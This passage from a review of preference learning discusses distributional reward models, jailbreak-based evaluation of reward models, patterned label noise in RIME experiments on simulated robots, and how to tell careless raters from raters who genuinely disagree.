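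They also prove that if every pair of answers is equally likely to come up, ordinary training instead ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of votes against all the others. Under this rule, a rater can help a favourite by dishonestly voting against its strongest rival. Ordinary training does rank answers by average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to each one, but it goes wrong when some answers divide people more than others.

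Distributional preference learning gives each answer a range of possible scores. One version learns a mean and a standard deviation, using the Gaussian formula that *Diverging Preferences* later adapted. Another learns a probability for each of several fixed scores.

A simulation in the paper shows how comparisons can reveal a spread. Each option has a number from 0 to 1. All raters value an option below 0.8 at its number, but above 0.8, half value it at twice its number and half at zero. Option 0.9 therefore wins about half of its comparisons, whether the other option is good or bad. Option 0.6 wins 70% of its comparisons and ranks higher in ordinary training, although its average value is lower. A merely mediocre option would beat bad options more often than good ones, so option 0.9's results are evidence of a spread, and the distributional models correctly gave the options above 0.8 a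 wide one.

The main experiment used Anthropic-HH, but the reward models' input didn't include whether a rater had judged helpfulness or harmlessness. The researchers then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The third column shows how often a model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
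|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, using the mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, using the 1% quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed scores, using the mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed scores, using the 1% quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

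Learning a distribution reduced the preference for harmful answers only when each answer was judged by the low end of its range. The researchers tested the reward models only on choices between prepared answers and didn't use them to train a chatbot.

The distributions also showed that the training data mixed helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. In the mean-and-spread version, differences between the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on helpfulness data alone, 77% with harmlessness data alone and 53% with both.

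Judging answers by the low end of their range worked because the disputed answers were dangerous. The same rule would count against the Pell Grant information, since most users dislike it and the low end of its range is −1. A cautious designer who detects a disagreement still has to work out which side to protect.

Later work mostly added information to make the spread easier to estimate, such as the tie thresholds in *Diverging Preferences* and the quality labels used by Fang's group. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) filters out logically inconsistent labels as errors and models disagreement over grades. For example, two raters may both call the better answer "good", while one calls the worse answer "normal" and the other calls it "bad". The method leaves out raters who disagree about which answer is better. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that even methods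 designed for diverse preferences can select a single target when several answers were acceptable.

### Errors that follow the behaviour

Even when there is one correct answer, a reliability score can mislead if mistakes follow a pattern. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on three simulated walking robots and three robot-arm tasks. A program compared pairs of clips by their true reward, and the researchers reversed 10% to 40% of its choices, either at random or for particular kinds of clip, such as similar-looking ones.

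They mainly tested RIME, a leading method for removing random errors from preference data. It keeps labels that fit the reward model's current predictions and reverses those that strongly contradict them. If the model gives the correct choice a probability of 95%, the divergence between label and prediction is 3.0 for a wrong label and 0.05 for a correct one. At 55%, the divergences are 0.8 and 0.6, so errors are hard to detect when the predicted probability is near 50%.

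These are RIME's average returns with 30% of the labels wrong:

| Which labels are wrong | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Pairs the reward model finds close | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Pairs with very different joint forces | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Pairs that look similar and that the model finds close | 369 | 295 | 156 |

Patterned errors lowered the return more than random ones on HalfCheetah and Quadruped but not on Walker. Across the three robots and eight kinds of patterned error, the return was lower than with random errors in 83% of cases at the 10% error rate, 46% at 20%, 75% at 30% and 67% at 40%. Each result averages only five runs, and the spread was wide (a standard deviation of 177 for the first Walker figure), so many of the differences could be due to chance.

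On HalfCheetah, when 40% of the labels were wrong and the errors fell on close calls, RIME's return was 2, while three methods with no error correction reached between 171 and 211. Li and colleagues also report that RIME failed to come first in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. Only the HalfCheetah figure counts against RIME, because four equally good methods would each fail to come first 75% of the time.

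Patterned errors can also be nearly harmless. When a small vision-language model acted as the rater for a pole-balancing task, 46% of its choices were wrong, but the agent's return was −201, compared with −2,237 for random errors at the same rate. Most of the mistakes involved nearly identical images, where a wrong choice matters little. With a larger model that was wrong 7% of the time, random errors did less damage than the model's own (−22 against −158), but the researchers ran this test only once. One can therefore learn little about the harm from a rater's error rate without also knowing where the errors fall.

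When Li and colleagues gave the learner advance information about the kind of error in the data, ignoring or discounting the most suspect pairs did better than RIME in the Walker task. They acknowledge that having this information in advance is a strict assumption.

### Replies in defence of reliability scores

A rater can have more than one reliability score. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems understand emotions, estimates a separate score for each rater on each emotional dimension, and calls it a "model estimate", not an independent measure of accuracy. *NUTMEG* uses information about raters' groups to keep systematic differences between groups while reducing errors. In the ten-rater example, a method like *NUTMEG*'s could keep both standards and still detect a careless rater in either group.

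Letting reliability vary by group doesn't help if the model still requires every group to share one ranking of the answers. Liu and colleagues fitted such a model to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a dataset with about 1,500 raters in 75 countries. The rationality coefficient β depended on the rater's age, religion, location and other characteristics. Being 55 to 64 years old raised β by 0.28 relative to the baseline group, and belonging to the "other" religion category lowered it by 0.035. The lower β could mean that raters in that category chose less carefully or that they preferred different answers, because the model can represent a group's different preferences only through β. The confidence intervals are also probably too narrow, since many of the comparisons came from the same people.

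Huang and colleagues reply that RGPO's latent preference is "not intended to force a single objectively correct answer" and serves as a statistical estimator that combines conflicting judgements. That is a reasonable description of a vote count. But in the same passage they assume a "ground-truth quality difference" between the answers, and their calculation treats departures from the inferred preference as errors, so a consistent minority still loses weight even if the result is called an estimator.

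### What more data can distinguish

Having each person rate the same item more than once separates stable views from unstable ones. In the ten-rater example, a strict rater would repeat every label, while a careless one would repeat 52%. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* recommends excluding or discounting responses that people don't repeat, and using methods that preserve diversity where genuine preferences differ. However, someone who has misread the instructions will also repeat their labels. The psychiatrists rated each answer only once, so their consistency is unknown.

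Another way to repeat a question is to ask more people. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites evidence that disagreement about whether one sentence follows from another persists with more ratings, so it can't all be noise. But disagreement caused by a shared misunderstanding would also persist.

If the data records who gave each rating, a program can check whether the same people dissent together. The three strict raters would agree with one another on all 40 disputed answers, which careless raters would almost never do. Grouping raters by background is a poor substitute for this check. Raters A and C disagreed most about boundaries, but both are child and adolescent psychiatrists, so grouping the experts by specialty could have put them together.

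Written reasons can separate mistakes from differences in interpretation. Annotators for *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, reviewed their own disagreements. They had first given identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted compatible answers as agreement, they agreed on at least 72% of comments for every question. In most of the remaining cases, they disagreed but accepted the other answer as a valid reading. A short note beside each harm score would probably have shown whether rater C had reversed the scale. Reasons can be incomplete or invented afterwards, which is one argument for Jafari and colleagues' proposal that experts state their approach before they start rating.

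Even when raters give honest and complete reasons, those reasons don't show which standard a chatbot should follow. As rater B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." Part of the dispute is factual. For example, following users over time could test whether cold answers discourage people from seeking help. But whether a chatbot must always say that it is an AI also depends on how one weighs the risk of misleading users against the risk of driving them away, and more ratings would only show how many experts take each side.
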